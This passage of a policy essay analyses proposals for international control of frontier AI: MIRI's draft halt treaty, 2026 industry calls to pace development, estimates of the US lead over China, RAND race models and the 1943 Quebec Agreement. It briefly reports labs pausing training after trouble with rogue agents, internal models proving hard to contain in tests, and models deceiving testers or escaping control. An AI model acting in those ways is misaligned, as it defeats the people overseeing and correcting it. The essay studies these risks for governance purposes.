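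This looked more plausible in 2024 than it does now. Satellites can detect a data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model. The leading companies also don't separate their most advanced work from their ordinary business. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude to the public and uses it to develop the next Claude. The company writes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that whoever cheats could take the lead. Countries have verified arms agreements before, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but Anthropic notes that the methods and the trust took decades to build. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge in a footnote that control would get harder if developers could spread training over many sites or do it with much less computing power.

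A weak coalition might have nothing to bargain with, which is why Aschenbrenner wants to negotiate only once the United States is clearly winning. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack before then, and might not give in afterwards. They also doubt that the winner would insist on safety, since the Trump administration has sought "global AI dominance" while showing little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

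The planners are surely right that bargaining requires leverage, but the coalition already has considerable leverage through its control of chips. It could offer some access to chips now in return for inspections, without building superintelligence first. Waiting could even reduce its leverage, as China's own chip industry catches up.

### A coalition with China in it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants the United States and China to form a coalition against superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is a draft of the agreement. The two countries would lead the coalition through an Executive Council, which could admit other powerful states later, and would try to bring in every country.

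Training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations would be illegal. That limit is a thousandth of the one in MacAskill's treaty and about a twentieth of what was used to train GPT-4. Developers could train models with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations if they had approval and were monitored, and could train smaller models freely. People could keep using existing AI. To enforce the limit, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and require any group of more than 16 Nvidia H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have physical access to the chips.

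The draft also restricts research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues say this is normally a bad idea but think it is unavoidable, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, an ability that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would need 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without monitoring. Eventually, consumer computers would be dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, so governments could watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. The coalition would start with sanctions against countries that openly refused to comply, and could go as far as disrupting their projects.

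Scher and colleagues' argument for a halt requires less certainty of catastrophe than Tegmark's. They expect misaligned superintelligence to be catastrophic, but argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt, because no other industry is allowed to run a risk anywhere near that large. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more. Amodei himself puts the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent.

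But a halt has its own risks, which should be weighed against the risks of not having one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead, everyone would lose some of the benefits of better AI, inspectors might learn military secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor researchers. If a secret project were close to success, leaders might have to choose between letting it finish and abandoning the halt to build superintelligence themselves. The halt could last decades, ending only when alignment researchers had a long record of success.

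The draft is also becoming harder to carry out as AI advances. It mainly limits training because Scher and colleagues hoped to stop before AI could do much of the work of developing AI. Once such systems exist, they write, governments would also have to control how people run models, which means more intrusive inspections. Anthropic's figures suggest that this point is close, if it hasn't already passed. As of mid-2025, Scher and colleagues thought neither government was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They propose starting with smaller steps that build confidence.

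### Wartime allies as the model

*The Coalition* (2025), by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, argues that the United States and China could set aside their quarrel if their leaders came to see superintelligence as at least as dangerous as the Nazis. It cites past enemies who joined forces against a greater threat. Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with Stalin as soon as Germany invaded the Soviet Union, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan.

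The team prefers this model to nonproliferation for two reasons. Nuclear nonproliferation lets the states that already have the weapon keep it, whereas under the MIRI agreement nobody could have superintelligence, not even a superpower. The team also thinks threats wouldn't deter some companies and governments, because they want the wealth and power so badly. Members of a wartime coalition accept enormous costs to defeat a threat. At its peak, the Second World War cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its annual output.

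The team admits that its threat is less clear and less external than an invading army, and this is a serious weakness. Stalin could see German tanks in his country, but the danger from superintelligence is a forecast that many experts dispute. It would also come from inside the coalition, from laboratories that each member might be tempted to keep running in secret in the hope of coming out on top. The wartime Allies could not have won by secretly building up the threat they were fighting.

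Wartime alliances don't last long, either. The longest on MIRI's list is the Chinese one, from 1936 to 1946, and most lasted less than five years. The draft agreement might have to hold for decades without a visible enemy to keep its members together, and the nuclear treaties are a better precedent for lasting that long.

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a June commentary for the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan (2026) welcomes Amodei's call for governments to be able to block dangerous models. But Ryan writes that Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons and then leaves the institutions of the nuclear age out of his plan. Those institutions, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and international inspectors, were for rivals as well as friends. A plague designed with AI, or a model that escaped control, would harm members and non-members alike, so a closed coalition can't see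 everywhere the danger might arise. It also can't expect countries to follow rules they had no part in writing.

Ryan wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification, and the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks to help set testing standards. A body with broader legitimacy than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. He recognises that verification may be difficult. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for checking compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, ending a decade of negotiations. Ryan takes this as a reason to start early, which is fair, but it is also a reason to doubt that a UN process could finish before the arrival of the systems it is meant to govern.

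His complaint about legitimacy applies to MIRI's draft at least as much as to Amodei's coalition. Under the draft, two governments, one of them not a democracy, would decide how the whole world may develop AI. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because rules can change faster when fewer parties have to agree. A country such as Brazil or Kenya might reasonably prefer Amodei's coalition because it could at least decline to join.

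### What the companies agreed to in 2026

During 2026 the companies building frontier AI moved towards some of these arguments. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or briefly pausing frontier development. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if there were systems for checking that developers around the world had really stopped, and if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it did not promise to do so. It undertook to start researching such systems and organising discussions about them straight away. It considers a pause by one company achievable immediately but of little use, because another company would take over the lead.

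On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,224 signatures. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Signing it doesn't commit anyone to slowing down, and the statement doesn't say when slowing down would become necessary. It doesn't mention China by name, although it says that countries as well as companies are under pressure not to slow down alone.

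The vagueness helped to attract signatures. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 but thought it played down the danger, especially by suggesting that security measures and oversight could contain self-improving AI. By one count, the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

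Amodei still wants to keep China behind, but he now also wants the means to pause together with it. Shortly before the statement appeared, he again warned that authoritarian governments might build models more powerful than America's, as the software developer Willison (2026) noted on his blog. The two aims are compatible, because a coalition that tracks chips to withhold them could use the same records to check a pause. But China would have to believe that the pause wasn't just another way to keep it behind.

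In September the companies went further. Pachocki wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that on 12 September, within nine hours of each other, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development. In an interview with Oreskovic the same day, Altman hinted at a safety pact between companies (*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026).

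An endorsement is not a binding commitment. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, note that any of the leading companies could slow down at any time, but that the companies' proposals depend on the others doing so too and, to some extent, on government regulation. OpenAI did take one costly step alone by postponing its initial public offering that year while it continued its safety work. Executives from Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have also promised to "self-police", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, so the companies would judge their own compliance.

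President Trump pushed back against the calls for a slowdown, and Rendall and colleagues quote him declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" His opposition matters because the companies have made their restraint depend partly on him. Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, says in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely anyway.

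The companies' statements don't bind the Chinese government or its laboratories. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a channel for AI at their summit in September 2026, although accounts of the summit differ. A channel can't by itself stop a training run or let an inspector into a data centre, but it could make each government a little more confident that the other would hold back. On Katzke and Futerman's reasoning, restraint depends most on that confidence. Anthropic says that a credible pause would require decisions on what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. The two governments could start discussing those questions before either was ready to pause.

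## Does a lead over rivals buy time for safety?

The planners also want to be able to slow down without needing China's agreement. All three designs rely on the argument that a large enough lead would let the coalition delay and still be first. If China is two years behind, the coalition can stop for a few months to do safety work when its tests show something worrying, but a stop that long would lose the race if China is only weeks behind.

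In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants the option to "spend some of our lead" on safety problems. He thinks it may be necessary to delay by six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or to move a large fraction of computing power from making AI more capable to alignment research. A two-year lead would allow this, but a two-month lead would leave no margin. MacAskill's proposal for Forethought would give the allied project a short-term monopoly on developing AGI, partly so that it has "breathing space" to slow down. Amodei would create a buffer by denying China chips.

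Some of these plans would make it easier than others to use a lead for safety. In Amodei's coalition, competing companies decide separately whether to pause, and a company six months ahead of every Chinese lab may be only weeks ahead of its American competitors. Aschenbrenner's merger and MacAskill's monopoly would both solve this problem, but Amodei's coalition would still need a way to get the companies to pause together.

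### The same months cannot be both kept and spent

A simple sum shows how quickly a lead gets used up:

*months available for delay = lead − months lost to theft or copying − months kept for military superiority*

Suppose, for illustration, that the coalition is nine months ahead, expects to lose three months to theft or copying, and has generals who insist on staying four months ahead. It could then delay for only two months, less than the three-month delay in Aschenbrenner's example. A six-month delay would require a 13-month lead.

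The last subtraction causes the most trouble for the plans, because the coalition must give up some of its lead to gain time for safety, and the months it gives up no longer protect it from China. Planners who count all nine months as protection can't also count them as time for safety.

This conflict gets worse as AI progress speeds up. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive in a fast intelligence explosion, because those months could separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it. He also thinks a delay may be most necessary during that period. He rejects a safety treaty with China partly because a state that fell a few months behind might never catch up. A president who believed this would find it hard to give up six months of a nine-month lead, especially since nobody could be sure how long the lead really was.

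How much of its lead the coalition must keep, rather than use for safety work, depends on how much military advantage the lead gives. According to *Situational Awareness*, a lead of a couple of years would probably let a state disarm a nuclear power by using better sensors to find its submarines, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage its forces, and missile defences to stop any remaining missiles. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that an attacker could never test such an operation under real conditions and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or take its systems off the network.

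If Fearon is right, a nuclear power could fall behind for a while without risking conquest, so the coalition could keep a smaller reserve. Cutting the reserve from four months to one would increase the time available for delay from two months to five. But decision-makers would have to believe him, and Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, points out that leaders will act on what they think AI can do, whether or not they are right.

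Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, criticizes advocates for treating the abilities of AI models as decisive and neglecting manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances. If those other factors still matter, being a few months ahead in models doesn't amount to military superiority. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to make them irrelevant.

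### How far ahead the United States is

Estimates of the US lead over China in 2026 range from almost nothing to about eight months. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index describes the gap as "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. In April the US government's testing centre, CAISI, estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because a small difference in scores can take many months to make up.

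On a combined index of AI capabilities from the research group Epoch AI, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot upset these estimates with its model Kimi K3. In tests by the evaluator Arena, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, which is building the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the release had "reset the AI race overnight". But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the model was well behind the American leaders at exploiting software flaws. CAISI based that comparison on a single benchmark, with 41 tasks for Kimi, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

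Britain's AI Security Institute also tested cyber abilities, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes its results. The Chinese models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed American models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months. The gap is still somewhat longer on tasks with many steps.

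These comparisons mostly cover public models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. The American lead may therefore be longer than the tests show, although Chinese labs could be holding models back too.

The next table subtracts the same illustrative amounts, three months and four months, from these estimates. The published gaps already reflect whatever Chinese labs have copied so far, so the three months here represent new losses, such as the theft of the latest model's weights.

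| Estimate of the lead | Months | Months left for delay |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute, cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 | None |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | 7 | None |
| CAISI, April 2026 | 8 | 1 |
| Epoch AI, longest gap since 2023 | 14 | 7 |
| Anthropic's hope for 2028 | 12 to 24 | 5 to 17 |

On current estimates, the coalition would have at most a month for safety. One could reasonably subtract less from its lead, but a six-month delay would still leave only two months of an eight-month lead to cover both theft and the time needed for military superiority.

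### What a pause would cost

The calculation assumes that China would carry on at full speed while the coalition waited. In a December post on LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that people should ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down, rather than how many months it is now. They distinguish the Chinese capability that comes from domestic chips, talent and data from the capability that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, distillation and the use of American models in research.

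During an American pause, Chinese labs would still make progress on their own, and for a while they would also keep copying existing American models. But copying helps a lab catch up much more than it helps it overtake. Once a Chinese lab had caught up, it would need its own research and computing power to go further. A coalition that only wants to avoid being overtaken could therefore pause for longer than one that insists on staying four months ahead.

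How much China relies on copying is disputed. Michael Kratsios, a US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and Kimi K3's weak cyber results lend the allegation some support, according to The Decoder. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither account gives a figure in months, so the estimate for copying used in the sum is still a guess.

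As tilmanr and Schaeffer point out, distillation may have a large effect and be relatively easy to fix. That suggests American companies should make their models harder to copy before they slow down.

Chip controls might also lengthen the lead. The US recently tightened them, and since 19 November has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to such data centres. Ahmed (2026) suggests in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

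That would be only a month more than CAISI measured in April, and far short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. Past gaps don't show how well the controls work, either. The United States began restricting advanced AI chips in October 2022, so every gap that Epoch AI has measured since 2023 arose under some version of the controls, and nobody knows how close China would be without them.

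### Getting more out of a short lead

A coalition that can give up only two months of its lead can still do safety research alongside development, as the leading companies already do, instead of stopping development completely. Suppose that progress is proportional to the computing power a project puts into it, which is a big simplification. If the project moved a quarter of its chips to alignment research for eight months, it would lose two months of its lead, the same as if it had stopped development for two months, but it would get eight months of well-resourced research.

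Setting aside some computing power for safety research works well for problems that researchers can study in advance, such as how to monitor a large number of AI agents. It works less well if the newest model has started deceiving its testers. Developers would then need to be able to stop, because continuing at three-quarters speed would mean building the next model before anyone understood what was wrong with this one.

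A lead also gives the coalition something to bargain with. If China paused at the same time, and each side could verify that the other had paused, the coalition could delay without losing any of its lead. But in Aschenbrenner's version, the United States offers a deal only once it is clearly going to win. It has to preserve its lead until then, though it may need to slow down for safety sooner.

### How a rival might react to a growing lead

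China could also try to stop the lead from growing. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe "mutually assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, named after the Cold War's mutually assured destruction. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) describes MAIM as a situation in which rivals would use preventive sabotage against any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI.

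If that is right, somebody will attack the data centres that produce a lead once the lead gets long enough. Aschenbrenner's "healthy" two-year lead might be well past that point. He acknowledges in a footnote that each side would have a big incentive to disable the other's superintelligence clusters before the other pulled irreversibly ahead.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a co-author of an earlier RAND critique of MAIM, argues that MAIM's threat of attack isn't credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also prevent the attack.

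These are good objections to a threat to destroy a whole national AI effort, but they don't rule out smaller attacks. Mueller notes in his chapter that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could remain covert, which makes them hard to deter by threatening retaliation. An attack that ruined one training run might delay the leader by a month or two, and the coalition would have to subtract that time from its lead as well.

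Mueller describes three ways to prevent attacks: making them likely to fail, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the rival, for example by being transparent or sharing technology. Protecting against attacks can make reassurance harder, because a coalition that hides its data centres to protect them has a harder time showing China that it has paused.

Another contributor, Sarah Kreps, thinks the long, uncertain period before AGI is the main danger, because states may misjudge what their rivals can do. She argues that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable, in which case delay would add risk even if China never caught up. Her argument depends on transparency, but governments that fear theft and sabotage are unlikely to be open about their work. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, considers speed itself a danger.

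#### RAND's model of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon's RAND paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), models a race between two countries mathematically. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risks. Only one country develops AGI and receives a payoff *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

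A country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average and loses *c*. If the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both accelerate. If *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game like Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. In both cases, a country that expects its rival to accelerate will also accelerate, because it loses *c* either way.

In another version, the countries invest round after round, and *p* is the probability that AGI doesn't arrive in a given round. Meanwhile they earn smaller returns from ordinary AI. Each country earns *C* per round if both hold back, and a country that accelerates alone earns *F*. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when:

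((1 − *p*) / *p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *C* − *F*

While AGI is far off, the prize and the danger carry little weight, so whether countries show restraint depends on ordinary returns. As AGI gets nearer, both count for more. Restraint becomes harder to sustain if countries value the prize more than they fear the danger, and easier if they fear the danger more. Countries can also enforce restraint by threatening to accelerate permanently after any breach, but only if they can detect one.

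The model treats the two countries as equals, so it doesn't directly test the argument for a lead, but a rough extension with invented numbers can. Suppose the difference between winning and losing, *A* − *B*, is 80 points and the shared cost is 20. If accelerating alone raises an equal country's chance of winning from 50 to 80 per cent, it gains 24 points, which is more than the shared cost, so both countries race.

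Now suppose one country has a lead and would win 90 per cent of the time if both held back. It has no reason to accelerate, because that would gain it at most 8 points. The country behind might raise its chance from 10 to 30 per cent by accelerating, but that is worth 16 points, which is still less than the shared loss from accelerating. Both can therefore hold back, as the planners hope. But if the country behind thinks the shared loss is only 10 points, it will accelerate, and the leader will then want to accelerate too. In this example, a lead produces restraint only if the rival also fears what it is building.

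Abraham and colleagues conclude that the United States and China would need a shared assessment of the risks and ways to verify each other's commitments. In a second RAND model, from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), the two countries end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would give them the most economic growth. Repeating the game makes the competition worse in Root's model but can support cooperation in the first. Root finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes accumulating risks such as misalignment. The results are too sensitive to the assumptions for either model to be much use as a forecast, but in both, cooperation depends on how seriously the countries take the shared dangers.

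#### Preparing to come second

Frelinger and Mueller propose that the United States prepare to get through the arrival of AGI safely, whoever develops it first. Under their "Rideout" strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They don't intend the strategy to win the race or slow AI down.

A country that could withstand a rival's temporary advantage would need to keep fewer months of its lead in reserve. It would also give China less reason to attack than a country openly seeking superiority would. Rideout could therefore free up time for safety without a longer lead, but the United States would still have to choose to use the time that way.

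### Has anyone spent a lead on safety?

No government appears to have deliberately given up part of a lead to gain time for safety research. The closest examples come from companies. In 2026, Anthropic and another leading lab revealed that they had temporarily paused some advanced training after trouble with rogue agents. Each company was responding to a particular problem, and the pauses may not have shortened the American lead at all.

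In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning. One would expect the leader to make this offer, since only the leader has a lead to give up. But a leader also benefits when everyone behind it agrees to slow down, so a better test would be whether Anthropic slowed down even if its rivals did not.

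Others object to slowing down at all. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump's view that winning is what counts. The same objection would apply to the alliance plans, because any delay under them would let the rival get closer. If American leaders see every slowdown as a gift to China, they won't slow down for safety, however long their lead.

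On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe it is safe to release their strongest internal models, which had proved hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

A company that kept a model internal would lose sales, but it wouldn't necessarily give up any of its lead, because it could still use the model to build the next one. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Neither company committed in its response to delaying its next training run.

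## Will the leading state share access and power with its allies?

American companies hold the lead that the planners want to protect, so the allies would depend on the United States for access to the best models. They would also want power, meaning a say in how the United States uses those models against other countries and whether it builds the next one. An ally can have access without power, as when a Japanese carmaker uses an American model but Japan's government has no influence over how the next model is trained.

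Aschenbrenner's model for sharing access and power with allies is the Quebec Agreement, the secret wartime pact on the atomic bomb. The agreement gave Britain both on paper, but Britain had lost most of that access and power within five years.

### What Britain got in 1943

Britain was initially ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. By July 1941 its scientists had concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready before the war ended. In October Roosevelt suggested a joint effort, but Churchill took two months to answer, and the projects stayed separate. By the following summer the Americans had overtaken the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British work, warned Churchill that it was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain would soon have little to bring to a merger. That winter the Americans, who thought they no longer needed much British help,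 stopped sharing most of what they knew.

Churchill persuaded Roosevelt to reopen the exchange, and on 19 August 1943 they signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). Its main terms were:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about it to third parties without the other's consent.
- The American president would decide what industrial or commercial benefits Britain could draw from the work after the war. Churchill gave up any claim beyond what the president considered "fair and just".
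- A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would agree the programme of work, share out scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement.

The promise to share information did not guarantee Britain what it would need to know if it wanted its own bomb. Scientists working on the same research problems would exchange everything, but the two sides would decide case by case how to share information about the design, construction and operation of large plants.

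Britain's veto was real while the war lasted. In July 1945 the senior British member of the committee consented to using the bomb against Japan, and the committee recorded this as its own decision. But the committee didn't supervise closely, since it met only eight times in its first two years.

In June 1944 the partners also set up the Combined Development Trust to buy uranium ore jointly, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department memorandum. The historian Andrew Brown writes that they expected to corner the world's supply and keep a shared monopoly after the war. Allied control of advanced chips is also an attempt to control an essential input.

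### How the sharing ended

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, New York, and rejected the Danish physicist Niels Bohr's proposal to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb. Bohr hoped this would lead to an agreement on international control before an arms race began. In a memorandum published as *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal*, after the British code name for the project, the two leaders ordered "the utmost secrecy" and an enquiry into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians. Vannevar Bush recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that he and Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell defended Bohr to Roosevelt as an important physicist who had contributed to the project.

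The secrecy around the Quebec Agreement kept Congress uninformed for longer than the Soviet Union. A Soviet spy reported details of the agreement to Moscow 16 days after it was signed, whereas the congressional committee on atomic energy first heard a summary in May 1947.

Roosevelt and Churchill also promised each other at Hyde Park to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat, until both agreed to end it. Roosevelt died seven months later, and American officials couldn't find an authentic copy of the memorandum. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of the British copy.

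In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. By the following spring they disagreed about what it meant. Britain had decided to build reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science, and that he would not have signed it if he had thought it went further. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, complained that the United States cooperated readily on raw materials, where it benefited, but much less on work that would benefit Britain.

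In August 1946 Truman signed the McMahon Act, which barred American officials from giving nuclear information to any foreign country, including Britain. British scientists still in America lost access to papers they had written days earlier. Congress had passed the law without knowing what Roosevelt had promised at Hyde Park.

Britain still had uranium to bargain with. Under a temporary deal of July 1946, it received half of all new uranium ore, more than it could use, while the American bomb programme ran short. By late 1947 the British stockpile was about 3,200 tons. When talks opened, the British negotiators had instructions not to ship any of it.

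The British gave way within weeks. Robert Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State*, told Congress that the Americans had changed British minds by arguing that no part of the Western world could feel secure if anything held up American bomb production. Under the new arrangement of January 1948, the United States would receive the Belgian Congo's entire output for two years and much of the British stockpile. Britain lost its veto over the bomb. In return it got an exchange of information in nine areas, which Lovett described as "heavily loaded in our favor", adding, "We stand to learn more than we give."

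Getting rid of the veto had been one of the main American aims. Jessup and Arneson's *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* reports that senators had been "very disturbed" to learn of it. The same record shows that little replaced it. In December 1950, after newspapers gave the impression that Truman might use the bomb in China, he told Attlee that he would not consider doing so without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether they should write this down. Truman said no, because if a man's word was no good, writing it down made it no better. American officials later asked the British to remove this exchange from their minutes. The British deleted it from the copy they sent to Washington but kept it in their own.

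In January 1947 Britain decided to develop its own nuclear weapons, partly out of resentment at the McMahon Act. Once it had them, Congress amended the law, and in 1958 Britain and the United States signed a Mutual Defence Agreement that let them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information.

### What the precedent can tell the allies

At each stage, the United States shared as much as it needed to. It wanted British scientists in 1943 and British uranium in 1948, and by 1958 Britain was a nuclear power with knowledge to offer. Between those dates, Britain's past help had little influence on American decisions. Attlee argued that Britain had given up its own wartime project for the joint one, but Truman didn't think this entitled Britain to anything.

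The episode also shows how little an ally can rely on a president's promise when Congress hasn't agreed to it. The Quebec Agreement was secret, the Hyde Park memorandum went missing, and Truman wouldn't write down his promise to consult. By contrast, Congress passed the law behind Intelsat, the satellite network, before other countries joined. An allied AI project that gave its members votes would probably need such a law first, and Congress would be most likely to object to those votes. The senators of 1947 objected to one friendly country having a veto over one weapon, whereas MacAskill's proposal would let any four of nine founders block the deployment of a system that might be more powerful.

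The allies' position looks better now than Britain's did. Britain lost its leverage over Washington once it handed over its uranium, which it could do in a single deal. The Netherlands can't give up its leverage so quickly, because chip factories need new machines, spare parts and technicians every year. American AI companies also have a reason to lobby for allied access, because they earn money from foreign customers, whereas the Manhattan Project had no customers at all.

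Other differences are worse for allies. Britain could regain American cooperation by building a bomb years after the Americans, because even a late and primitive bomb deters an attacker. An ally that matched today's best AI model ten years from now would have something nearly worthless. Britain's scientists also brought home knowledge from Los Alamos that no law could take away. A foreign company that uses an American model over the internet doesn't learn how to build one, so the United States can share AI more safely than it could share bomb designs, and withdraw it much more easily.

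### Pax Silica

Today's coalition looks more like the Combined Development Trust than the Combined Policy Committee. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure AI supply chains, and seven countries signed its declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The European Union, Germany and the Netherlands joined in June. Taiwan has endorsed the principles in a separate statement rather than signing.

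Pax Silica's members include seven of the nine countries that MacAskill wants as founders, all but Canada and New Zealand. But Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, which aren't democracies, have also signed, presumably because they have money, energy or minerals to offer. Amodei would have required such countries to reject AI-powered repression before they joined.

The declaration isn't binding. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as a declaration of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies and serves mainly as a signal to the rest of the world. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the members "understand the importance" of cooperating to protect sensitive technologies and say they intend to act against unfair trade practices such as dumping.

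Members get access to shared investments, but the sums so far are small. In July the State Department invited bids for three grants of between $1 million and $50 million, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The grants would fund a platform to speed up shipments of chips and minerals by recording where they come from, starting with a trial in Panama's ports.

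AI safety has little place in Pax Silica. ITIF lists the areas of cooperation as critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, with no mention of testing AI models. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) does list "developing trustworthy systems" as an aim, but Pax Silica's work so far concerns whether a system was made by a friendly country rather than whether it behaves well.

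The second Pax Silica summit, on 25 and 26 June 2026, produced the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, usually called the AI Opportunity Statement. The United States and 34 partners signed it. The signatories support "pro-innovation" regulation, want private money to flow across borders, and hope to expand access to computing power and export AI systems together. The statement repeatedly applies the word "trusted" to partnerships, semiconductors, connectivity and models, but never uses the word "safety". Nearly every commitment begins with a phrase such as "we aim to" or "we seek to".

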